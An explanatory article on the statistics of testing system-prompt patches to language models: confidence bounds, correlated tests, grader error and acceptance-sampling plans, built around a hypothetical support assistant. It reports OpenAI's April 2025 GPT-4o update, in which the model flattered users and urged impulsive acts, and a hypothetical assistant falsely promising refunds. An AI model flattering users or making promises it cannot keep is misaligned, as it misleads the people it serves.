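# How much finite testing can establish that a system-prompt fix works

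## What a behavioural patch is, and what it means for one to work

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a language model reads before the user's first message. Operators, the companies and individuals who build products on a model, use it to tell the model what product it is part of and how to behave there. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic sets out how its Claude models should act, gives the example of an airline whose customer-service prompt forbids discussing current weather, probably because customers might take such remarks as authoritative advice on delays. Developers also write system prompts for their own products. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the Claude apps begin every conversation with one, which the company updates periodically to improve the model's responses.

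A behavioural patch is a prompt change aimed at stopping one specified behaviour. When a deployed model does something its operator does not want, the operator can add or rewrite a line of the prompt without changing the model's weights, the numbers that training produced.

The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further. Anthropic warns in its developer guidance that fine-tuning can take hours or days and needs expensive hardware and labelled data, whereas a prompt change shows results almost at once. A patch is also easy to undo. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example. GPT-5.5 habitually brought goblins into its metaphors, and its training had begun before staff traced the habit to a faulty reward signal. They added an instruction against the habit to the prompt of Codex, the company's coding tool, and published a command that removes the instruction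 for users who want the goblins back.

### ChatGPT in April 2025

The best-known patch addressed a more serious problem. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode.

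The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the testing before the release. The offline evaluations, sets of test questions that staff run on a model before users see it, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model and OpenAI looked at their ratings and preferences. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the release evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the model.

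By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night its staff changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published the old and new wording from a leaked copy. The staff had removed an instruction to "match the user's vibe" and added one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison at first thought the deleted line had caused the sycophancy, but he later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that it had not. In its early assessment, the company attributed the problem to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened the reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

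So the patch was meant to counteract a behaviour whose source lay outside the system prompt. OpenAI wrote that the aim was to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it is hard to say how well the patch worked, because neither account gives a rate of sycophantic replies before or after the change, and the rollback began within a day. This uncertainty may have been acceptable for a stopgap that took almost no effort and had to hold only until the old model was back. An operator who means to keep a patch for months needs more evidence that it works.

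### Why the same question gets different answers

Part of the difficulty is that a language model can answer the same message differently each time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain the mechanism. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and the software then usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The probability of token i is

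exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. In their toy example a support agent has read the words "refund order please" and has four possible next steps. At a temperature of 1 it looks up the order with probability 0.637, escalates the case with 0.202, asks for clarification with 0.142 and denies the request with 0.019. A tester who sends the message once will probably not see a denial. Among a thousand customers about nineteen would get one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the chance of a denial to 0.001, and raising it to 2 lifts it to 0.079. Each token also becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one, so a small early difference can send the rest of a conversation somewhere else.

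Setting the temperature to zero often fails to end the variation, even though it makes the software always take the highest-scoring token. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked an open model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The variation arose because servers process simultaneous requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds, so a different order can change the last digits and with them which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. When the researchers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 answers matched, though in a separate speed test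 their improved version took 42 seconds over a job that normally took 26. An operator who rents a model from a provider usually cannot change these routines. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists the regression suite, a set of tests that developers rerun after every change, among the tools whose users wrongly assume that one prompt yields one output.

A passed test records one sample of the assistant's behaviour. If the assistant misbehaves in some situation one time in 25, a single test of that situation has a 24 in 25 chance of passing. Calling a behaviour "fixed" is therefore a claim about the probability that it will occur.

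### Three meanings of "it works"

The running example from here on is an invented company whose support assistant handles 50,000 billing conversations a day. In 4% of them, or 2,000 a day, the assistant promises a refund that it cannot grant. The team adds a line to the system prompt telling it not to promise a refund unless the billing system has approved it. The product's owner wants the rate below 1%, or fewer than 500 false promises a day. Before release, the team runs 300 tests, made up of 30 scenarios from past complaints about false promises, each in 10 wordings. Each test is one scripted conversation, run once. All 300 pass, and the team reports that the patch works.

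That report could mean that false promises are now rarer than before. To check this, the team would need to compare the 300 passes with the assistant's results on the same tests without the new line. If the assistant would have passed nearly all of them anyway, the team has learned very little about the line.

The owner is more likely to hear a different claim, that the rate in real use is now below 1%. A patch that cuts the rate from 4% to 2% is a real improvement but still leaves 1,000 false promises a day, twice what the owner will accept. The rate may also have dropped below 1% only because the provider updated the model in the same week. We can judge how strongly 300 passes support a limit of 1% by calculating a confidence bound from them.

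Customers and colleagues may infer a third claim, that nothing else got worse. An assistant can stop making false promises by refusing to talk about refunds, even with customers whose refund the billing system has already approved. The suite would not catch this, because it tests only for false promises. OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 had a similar gap. The damage appeared in a quality that the company had not thought to measure before release.

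### Demand, grader, profile, failure probability

Measuring a quantity like "the rate in real use" requires definitions, which software reliability engineering has had for decades. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) applies them to language models. Zhao argues that a service's reliability depends on who uses it and for what, so a score for the model alone cannot express it.

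The unit of counting is the demand, one piece of use that an assessor judges as a whole. In Zhao's hypothetical billing-support service, a demand is a conversation that starts with a new dispute and ends with an answer, a handover to a person, the customer giving up, or a limit on the number of turns. The assessor has to decide beforehand how each ending counts. In the refund example, a demand is also one billing conversation, and a false promise in the ninth message counts as much as one in the first. A suite that checked only the assistant's opening reply would test only part of each demand.

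A grader, which reliability engineers call the oracle, must then decide whether a given conversation contained a failure. The grader may be a person, a rule or another model. Zhao distinguishes the failure from the grader's verdict because graders make mistakes. If the assistant writes "I'll make sure you get your money back," a rule that searches for the word "refund" will miss it. Human raters may disagree over whether it is a promise, and model graders have known biases, such as a preference for longer answers or for their own. A team that narrows its definition of a promise will see the measured failure rate fall even though the assistant's behaviour hasn't changed.

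The operational profile is the probability distribution of demands and conditions in real use: which kinds of conversation occur, and how often. The failure probability is the chance that a demand drawn from that profile ends in the specified failure. If P(x) is the share of demands of kind x, and q(x) is the chance that the assistant fails on such a demand, then the failure probability is

p = Σ P(x) · q(x),

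with the sum running over all kinds of demand. Zhao writes the formula for a conventional program, where a given input either always fails or never does, so that q is 0 or 1. For a model that samples its answers, q can lie anywhere between.

The company's 4% might be an average over two kinds of conversation. Nine in ten are routine questions, where the assistant fails 1% of the time, and one in ten is a disputed charge, where it fails 31% of the time (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 31% = 4%). If a price rise then doubles the share of disputes to two in ten, the failure probability rises to 7%, even though the assistant hasn't changed. In real services, failures can be even more concentrated. When OpenAI examined mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's live traffic, users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions. Their rate per response was nearly 80 times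 that of everyone else. A test set with no Nerdy conversations would have badly underestimated how common the habit was.

Zhao also counts the system prompt as part of the system under assessment, along with the weights, the sampling settings and any documents the model retrieves, so a behavioural patch creates a new version of that system. Months of good records from the old prompt may be useful background, but the patched assistant needs its own evidence.

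### Testing to find faults and testing to accept

The kind of evidence the 300 tests provide depends on their purpose. Zhao distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. In debug testing, testers look for failures so that engineers can remove the faults behind them, and they deliberately favour hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in service and assess whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Zhao compares debug testing to driving lessons, where the instructor makes the learner repeat the manoeuvres that go badly, and acceptance testing to the driving exam, where the examiner follows a set protocol to reach a verdict.

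The distinction is much older than language models. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, a handbook for suppliers of the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) describe a method in which a random process generates test cases with the same probabilities as in actual use. In their view, only this method directly supports reliability estimates, and therefore decisions to accept a product. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) write in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* that debug methods provide no "technically defensible assessment" of the resulting reliability.

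Faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM software products by Edward Adams, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

A test suite built from past failures is a debug suite, however large it grows. The company runs ten tests for each of its 30 scenarios, whether a scenario comes up a hundred times a day or has happened only once. The suite has no tests for situations that nobody complained about, even if something went wrong in them. A customer who was promised a refund on Monday may not notice for weeks that it hasn't arrived.

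Past failures are harder than ordinary conversations, so an assistant that passes all of them will probably often do even better in ordinary use. But this reasoning assumes that the old cases are still the hard ones. The team wrote its new line with those complaints in view, and may have fixed them and little else. The reasoning also assumes that everything outside the suite is easier than what is inside, which nobody has checked. Frankl and colleagues showed with a simple mathematical model that the testing technique that is best at finding failures can leave a program less reliable than a rival technique would, because it may find trivial problems and miss the frequent ones.

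The team also cannot simply reweight its results. Zhao allows one set of tests to serve both purposes through importance sampling, in which testers run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use and then correct for the excess. Testers must know the probability with which each case entered the suite, and the suite must include cases from every part of the profile, but a folder of complaints meets neither condition.

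The folder is still valuable for its own purpose. Frankl and colleagues grant that debug testing may find more faults if the testers' hunches about where to look are sound, while operational testing delivers its promised benefit only if the test profile matches real use. Old failures are also useful for checking whether a particular fix still has an effect. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) reports a replay of five past mistakes by AI coding agents, with and without the fixes that followed them, some of which were prompt rules. And if even one of the company's 300 tests had failed, the team would have known for certain that the new line does not always work in that scenario.

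Checking the patch against the owner's limit of 1% requires an acceptance test. For the hypothetical billing service, Zhao would accept the new version only if the upper confidence bound on its failure probability is below 2.5%. This bound is set above the estimate to allow for luck in the sample. An estimate of 1.8% with a bound of 2.9% would not be enough, even though the true probability might well be below 2.5%. To test its own patch this way, the company would draw a random sample from the 50,000 conversations that customers start each day, which are mostly routine and rarely about refunds, and see how the patched assistant handles the sample.

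## What a run of passed tests says about the failure rate

Suppose the company's 300 tests had been independent conversations, drawn at random from real use and graded without error. The actual tests, 30 complaints in ten wordings each, meet none of these conditions. The ideal case comes first because it gives the strongest conclusion that 300 passes could support.

### The bound after a clean run

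If the assistant fails on a share p of demands, it passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. At the old failure rate of 4%, a clean run of 300 tests would happen about five times in a million. At 2% the chance is 0.2%, at 1% it is 4.9%, and at 0.1% it is 74%. So a clean run is strong evidence against a rate of 4%, but it can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from zero.

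The upper confidence bound is the failure rate at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 300 tests the bound is 0.99%. The company would meet the owner's limit of 1% with one test to spare.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. When a suite is small, the failure rate could still be high even if every test passes. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports no false alarms among 20 components of an AI evaluation, and calculates that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 13.9%.

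A team can also use the rule in reverse, dividing 3 by the limit it wants to support to get roughly the number of tests it has to pass.

| Limit on the failure probability | Passes needed, with no failures | False promises a day that the limit still allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 500 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5 |

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the same three test counts for safety evaluations. A limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. To support a limit of 0.01%, the company would have to test more conversations than its customers start in half a day.

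If some tests fail, the tester asks a slightly different question: at what failure rate would a result this good or better have a chance of only 5%? With k failures in n tests, the bound is the p that solves

Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i) = 0.05,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to k and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i tests fail. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. One failure in 300 raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.57%, two raise it to 2.08% and three to 2.56%. A single failure would therefore put the company over its limit, even though the observed rate would be only 0.33%. How many failures to tolerate is something a team has to settle before it starts testing.

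The test also has to count the same thing the claim is about. Kaur takes an example from the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The exact two-sided 95% interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and counted prompts rather than responses. A claim about how often users receive a harmful response needs the rate per response, which can't be calculated from the published figures.

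### Which formula to use

Many evaluation reports use a different error bar, based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller (2024) recommends it for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error for a pass rate s over n tests is √(s(1 − s)/n). With a perfect score, s is 1 and the standard error is zero, so the company would be reporting a failure rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

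Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against this method for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same weakness, because resampling 300 passes can only produce passes. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports simulations of pass-or-fail evaluations with 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals contained the true value 82.5% of the time, compared with 95.3% for a formula called the Wilson interval.

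Researchers agree less about what to use instead. Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary and prefer Wilson or Bayesian ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) finds both Wilson and Clopper–Pearson reasonable. Wilson intervals are slightly narrower, but Clopper–Pearson intervals contain the true value at least 95% of the time in every setting.

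After 300 passes, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.89%, which works out to about 50 fewer false promises a day than the exact bound. However, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.9% would have a 6.6% chance of passing all 300 tests, which is more than the 5% risk the owner agreed to. The Wilson bound performs well on average, which suits researchers who report many scores, but an owner who has to accept or reject one patch is better off with the exact bound and loses little by using it.

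### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the testing procedure. If a team ran 300 tests on each of many patches that fail at least 1% of the time, no more than about 5% of those patches would pass every test. Salako and Zhao (2022) explain classical confidence in much the same way in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. The 95% is not the probability that this particular patch fails less than 1% of the time, though Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly misread confidence intervals this way.

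The chance that a bad patch passes can be very different from the chance that a passing patch is bad. Suppose that of 1,000 candidate patches, 900 leave the failure rate at 1.2% and 100 cut it to 0.1%. About 24 of the bad patches would pass all 300 tests by luck, along with about 74 of the good ones. Roughly a quarter of the patches that passed would then be over the owner's limit, even though fewer than 3% of the bad patches passed. How much to trust a pass therefore depends partly on how good the patches were to begin with, which the tests can't show.

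### A published case: 604 passes in 604 trials

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (LaVoie, Andujar Lugo and colleagues, 2026) applies the zero-failure bound to a real system, which turns written descriptions of engineering systems into SysMLv2, a formal modelling language. A language model writes a draft, a checking tool lists the errors, and the language model revises the draft until the tool finds none. The researchers ran 151 descriptions through four language models, for a total of 604 cases. Only 309 first drafts passed the check, but all 604 cases passed after at most seven rounds of repair.

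With no failures, the lower bound on the success rate is 0.05^(1/604), or 99.51%, so the failure rate is below about 0.5% with 95% confidence. LaVoie and colleagues limit this claim to descriptions like those in their benchmark, and to the repair program, checking tool and mixture of four models they tested. The check establishes only that a modelling tool will accept the file, and they point out that a file can pass and still describe the wrong system.

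The calculation treats the 604 cases as independent, but they consist of 151 descriptions, each tested on four models. If a description that makes one model fail usually makes the others fail too, the evidence is closer to 151 independent cases than to 604, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 2%. An engineer who plans to use just one of the four models also has only 151 passes to rely on.

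### Predicting the next conversations

To give a probability that this patch meets the limit, the team needs a prior, a probability distribution representing its beliefs about the failure rate before testing. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Bayes' theorem then weights each rate by the chance that it would have produced the results. After n passes and no failures, the updated distribution has density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, where p is the failure rate.

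For 300 passes, 95% of this distribution lies below 0.99%, almost the same as the confidence bound. But a team that accepts the prior can now say there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.99%. The mean of the distribution is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.33%, or about 166 false promises a day.

The same distribution gives predictions. At a failure rate of p, the next m demands all pass with probability (1 − p)^m. Averaging over the updated distribution gives

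∫₀¹ (n + 1)(1 − p)^n · (1 − p)^m dp = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

After 300 passes, the next conversation has a 99.7% chance of passing. The chance that the next 300 all pass is 301/601, or about one half, and the company's customers start that many conversations in under nine minutes. The chance that all of the next day's 50,000 conversations pass is 301/50,301, or 0.6%. The owner can tolerate up to 500 false promises a day, so these odds are no reason to reject the patch. But 300 passes would be far too few for a failure that must not happen even once.

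Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a continuously running program that has gone t₀ hours without failing. If the assessor starts with a uniform prior over its failure rate per hour, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a failure-free test supports even odds only for a further period as long as the test. Civil aircraft were required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. By this reasoning, testers would have to observe a billion failure-free hours to get even odds of a billion more.

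Engineers may have good reasons to think a program is reliable before they test it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore asked what an assessor would have to believe beforehand to reach even odds of a million hours without failure after testing for only a thousand. In two of their examples, nearly all of the final confidence was there before the test. In one, the assessor started out giving the program a 45.8% chance of lasting a million hours, and the thousand hours of testing raised this to 50%. In the other, the starting figure was 49.9%.

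The company can try the same exercise. Nobody thinks the patched assistant might fail in 90% of conversations, so the team could replace the uniform prior with one that runs only from 0 to 4%. This changes almost nothing, because the 300 passes already make higher rates very unlikely. Optimism about rates near zero matters much more. If the team gives the new line an even chance of having eliminated false promises and spreads the rest of its belief evenly from 0 to 4%, the chance of a clean day after the same 300 passes is 92% instead of 0.6%.

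Such a prior is hard to justify. A model that samples its words gives even unlikely ones some probability, so a rate of exactly zero is a strong assumption. The team's record with earlier patches may not help, because Littlewood and Strigini show that a short record supports little. Starting from ignorance, n successes in n attempts give the next attempt a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2), so after five successful patches in a row, the sixth has an 86% chance of working.

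### Ten wordings of one complaint

All of this assumed 300 independent tests, but the company tested 30 scenarios in ten wordings each. If the assistant handles a complaint correctly in nine wordings, it will probably handle the tenth correctly too, so the tenth test adds little evidence.

Statisticians measure this overlap with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two results from the same scenario are no more alike than results from different scenarios, and 1 if results from the same scenario always agree. To see its effect, score each failure as 1 and each pass as 0, and let σ² be the variance of one result. The sum of m results from one scenario has variance

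mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ],

because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρσ². With n tests in total there are n/m scenarios, so the variance of the overall failure rate is

(n/m) · mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n² = σ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ] / n.

The variance would be σ²/n if the tests were independent. The n related tests are therefore as precise as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. This number is called the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.3, the company's 300 tests are equivalent to 300/3.7, or about 81, independent ones. Putting 81 into the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 3.6%, or about 1,800 false promises a day, compared with 2,000 before the patch.

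Kaur warns that this last step is only a rough approximation, because the effective sample size comes from a formula for variance and isn't a real count of tests. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. Under that model, with ρ still at 0.3, the company's bound is 2.3%. That is much lower than 3.6%, but both figures are well above the owner's 1%.

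Adding more wordings per scenario would barely help. As m grows, the effective number of tests per scenario approaches 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here, so by this measure 30 scenarios can never count as more than 100 tests. The team could avoid this loss by using the same budget for 300 separate scenarios with one wording each.

ρ varies widely between evaluations. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a case much like the company's. A small language model answered 100 maths problems, either from 100 templates or from 10 templates with 10 variants each. Using 10 templates instead of 100 raised the standard deviation of the score from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points, and ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only 51% of the time. For coding tasks from the same software repository, the correlation was close to zero. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a moderate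 value for repeated answers to the same prompt, which made 2,400 responses worth about 407 independent ones. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, questions built from the same rule were almost interchangeable.

| Results that share a source | Measured ρ | What the company's 300 tests would be worth | Rough upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks from one repository (Qiu) | 0.04 | 225 | 1.3% |
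| Answers to one prompt (*Who Gets Named*) | 0.26 | 90 | 3.3% |
| Variants of one maths template (Qiu) | 0.74 | 39 | 7.4% |
| Questions from one maintenance rule (*DiagnosticIQ*) | 0.90 | 33 | 8.7% |

These figures come from other tasks, and false promises may cluster more or less than wrong answers in maths. The company can't measure ρ from its own 300 passed tests, because identical results contain no variation to analyse.

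Researchers disagree about how to handle this. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which are calculated using the correlations within the results themselves. On one reading benchmark, they were about three times as large as ordinary standard errors, but when every test passes, both are zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors performed badly on small evaluations in general, and recommend a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues also favour explicit statistical models in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results and uses it to widen the intervals, which contained the true average score 93% to 98% of the time in Qiu's tests.

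Qiu's approach suits the company best. The team could run the unpatched assistant on the same 300 tests, estimate ρ from how its failures cluster by scenario, and use that value as a working estimate for the patched version.

Tests can also share a condition that is harder to notice than a shared scenario. Suppose the assistant makes false promises only when the billing system is slow to respond, and the team runs all 300 tests on an afternoon when it is fast. Every test passes, and 3,000 more that afternoon would pass too. Salako and Zhao describe the extreme case, in which results are so strongly correlated that the tests in a run either all pass or all fail. A system with a failure probability of 4% would then have a 96% chance of passing every test, however many the team ran.

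### Why temperature zero does not help

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to avoid these problems, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. A score varies with both the model's answers and the tester's choice of questions. Lowering the temperature reduces only the variation in answers, and it can make the choice of questions matter more.

In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At normal temperature, the variance due to the choice of questions is 1/12. At temperature zero, the model always gets a question right if its chance was above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise, so the variance triples to 1/4.

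Changing the temperature can also shift the average failure rate. At the product's normal temperature, the company's assistant makes a false promise 31% of the time in a disputed-charge conversation. If its most likely reply is the correct one, it may still pass that test every time at temperature zero.

The binomial calculation still applies to randomly drawn conversations when the product runs at temperature zero, because the team doesn't know which messages customers will send or which of them will trigger a failure. Zhao makes this point about conventional programs, which need probabilistic assessment even when the same input always gives the same output. Repeating the same conversation at temperature zero adds almost no information. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, has 225 short scenarios. Treating repeated runs at temperature zero as independent would have counted the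 225 scenarios as 6,750 observations and made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

Reruns often have limited value at other settings too. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between runs of the same coding task. At a correlation of 0.59, no number of reruns gives more information than 1.7 independent tests.

### A grader that misses failures

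A test also passes when the assistant fails and the grader doesn't notice. Suppose the grader catches 80% of false promises. A random test then produces a recorded failure with probability 0.8p, so the zero-failure calculation bounds 0.8p instead of p. The team divides by 0.8 to bound the true failure rate, which raises the bound from 0.99% to 1.24%, or about 620 false promises a day. The team can ignore false alarms here because they would only have made a clean run less likely.

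The 80% is an estimate. If the team collected 50 known false promises and the grader caught 40 of them, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its catch rate would be about 68%. Dividing by 0.68 instead of 0.80 raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.5%.

Asking the same model to grade each conversation several times does little to correct grading errors, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. Different graders can also make the same mistakes, so Zhao recommends checking graders against cases that experts have audited.

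Grader error adds to the problem of related tests. If ρ is 0.3 and the grader catches 80% of failures, the beta-binomial bound rises from 2.3% to roughly 2.9%, and the rougher bound rises from 3.6% to 4.5%. By the rougher calculation, 300 passes out of 300 would not rule out the 4% failure rate the assistant had before the patch.

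## Pass rules, their two kinds of error, and repeated attempts

Even with a confidence bound, the owner still has to decide whether to accept or reject the patch. Buyers of manufactured goods have long faced the same choice. An army can't test-fire every bullet in a shipment, because it would have none left to use, but it risks sending duds into battle if it doesn't test any. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes Harold Dodge's solution, which was to draw a random sample from the shipment, or lot, and accept or reject the whole lot based on the sample. Dodge and Harry Romig popularised this method, called acceptance sampling, and the US military used it on bullets during the Second World War.

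The military later published standard tables of sampling plans. The last edition, *MIL-STD-105E*, came out in 1989, and the military cancelled it in 1995. Civilian versions are still current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issued the third edition of its tables, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), in January.

NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is for deciding whether to accept a lot, not for estimating its quality. An owner who wants to know how many false promises to expect each day still has to calculate a bound.

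### Two plans for the same patch

In the simplest kind of plan, the tester draws n items and rejects the lot if more than c of them fail. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls this an (n, c) plan. The company's rule of 300 tests with no failures is a (300, 0) plan. If conversations fail independently with probability p, the chance of accepting the patch is

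P(accept) = Σ C(n, i) · p^i · (1 − p)^(n−i),

where the sum runs from i = 0 to c. This is the sum behind the Clopper–Pearson bound, but here the tester calculates it for every p before running any tests. The graph of the answers is the plan's operating characteristic curve.

The curve shows both mistakes a tester can make. Consumer's risk is the chance of accepting a lot with a failure rate that the buyer finds unacceptable. Producer's risk is the chance of rejecting a lot that is good enough. NIST gives typical values of 1% to 20% for each. For the refund patch, the unacceptable rate is 1%. Suppose the owner and the team agree that 0.2%, or 100 false promises a day, is good enough.

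| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 300 tests and no failures allowed | Chance of passing with 775 tests and three failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 93% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 46% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |

Suppose a patch cuts false promises from 2,000 a day to 100. The team would reject it about 45% of the time under the (300, 0) plan and 7% of the time under the (775, 3) plan. This rejection rate, the producer's risk, is 24% with 473 tests and one failure allowed, and 13% with 628 tests and two failures allowed.

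The consumer's risk is about 5% in all of these plans. Although the (775, 3) plan tolerates some failures, it is just as strict as the zero-failure plan at a true failure rate of 1%, and stricter at 2%. Its extra 475 tests mainly make it less likely that a good patch is rejected by chance. Whether they are worth the money depends on how much harm a wrong rejection does. If the team would keep the old prompt for another week, customers would receive about 13,000 false promises that the good patch would have prevented.

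Neither plan distinguishes well between rates near the limit. A patch with a true rate of 0.5% comfortably meets the owner's requirement, but under either plan it fails more often than it passes.

### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

If a patch fails four of its first 50 tests, the team gains little by running the other 725. The statistician Abraham Wald devised a sequential test that ends as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester tracks the probability of the results so far if the failure rate is 1%, divided by their probability if it is 0.2%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.01/0.002, which is 5, and each pass by 0.99/0.998, or about 0.992.

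The two sides have agreed on a producer's risk α and a consumer's risk β. The tester rejects the patch when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and accepts it when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With α at 7% and β at 5%, these limits are 13.6 and 0.054.

In practice the team only has to count passes and failures. It accepts the patch after 364 passes with no failures, and each failure raises the required number of passes by 200. It rejects the patch if the second failure comes before the 76th pass or the third before the 276th, and this cut-off rises by 200 for each further failure.

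| True failure rate | Average number of tests | Chance of accepting the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 560 | 96% |
| 0.5% | 720 | 52% |
| 1% | 360 | 5% |
| 4% | 56 | almost none |

The saving is largest for patches that do nothing, but the team can get part of it without Wald's method. Under the (775, 3) plan, the team can stop at the fourth failure, because the patch has already failed the plan. At a 4% failure rate, that happens after 100 tests on average. The main advantage of the sequential test is that it also ends early for good patches, after about 560 tests instead of 775. ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2017) puts the largest possible saving at 85%, for batches of very good quality.

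The standard also lists drawbacks. Wald's original test has no maximum length, and it can take a long time to reach a decision on a patch whose true rate is near the middle of the range. At a true rate of 0.5%, about three runs in ten would go past 775 tests. ISO's plans therefore set a cap before inspection starts. A sequential plan can also take longer when inspectors could have tested many items at once. Teams testing a language model usually can, since they can run hundreds of simulated conversations in parallel. The company would save on model usage and graders' time but might wait longer for the result. It could compromise by running batches of 50 and checking the count after each one.

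ISO does not allow inspectors to switch types of plan once they have started. If the results influence the choice of rule, the operating characteristic curve no longer describes the procedure they are using.

### A prompt is a process, not a lot

A lot is finite, and its contents exist before the inspector arrives. If 10 bullets out of 1,000 are duds, an inspector who tests all 1,000 will find every one. In a random sample of 300, the chance of finding no duds is

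C(990, 300) / C(1000, 300) = 2.8%.

*Types of Sampling Plans*, part of the documentation for the statistics program SAS, calls this Type A sampling. In Type B sampling, the sample stands for a process that keeps producing items, and the binomial formula applies. Testing a system prompt is Type B sampling because the supply of conversations is unlimited, so testing 300 of them doesn't reduce the number left untested. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 conversations is 4.9%, however many customers the company has.

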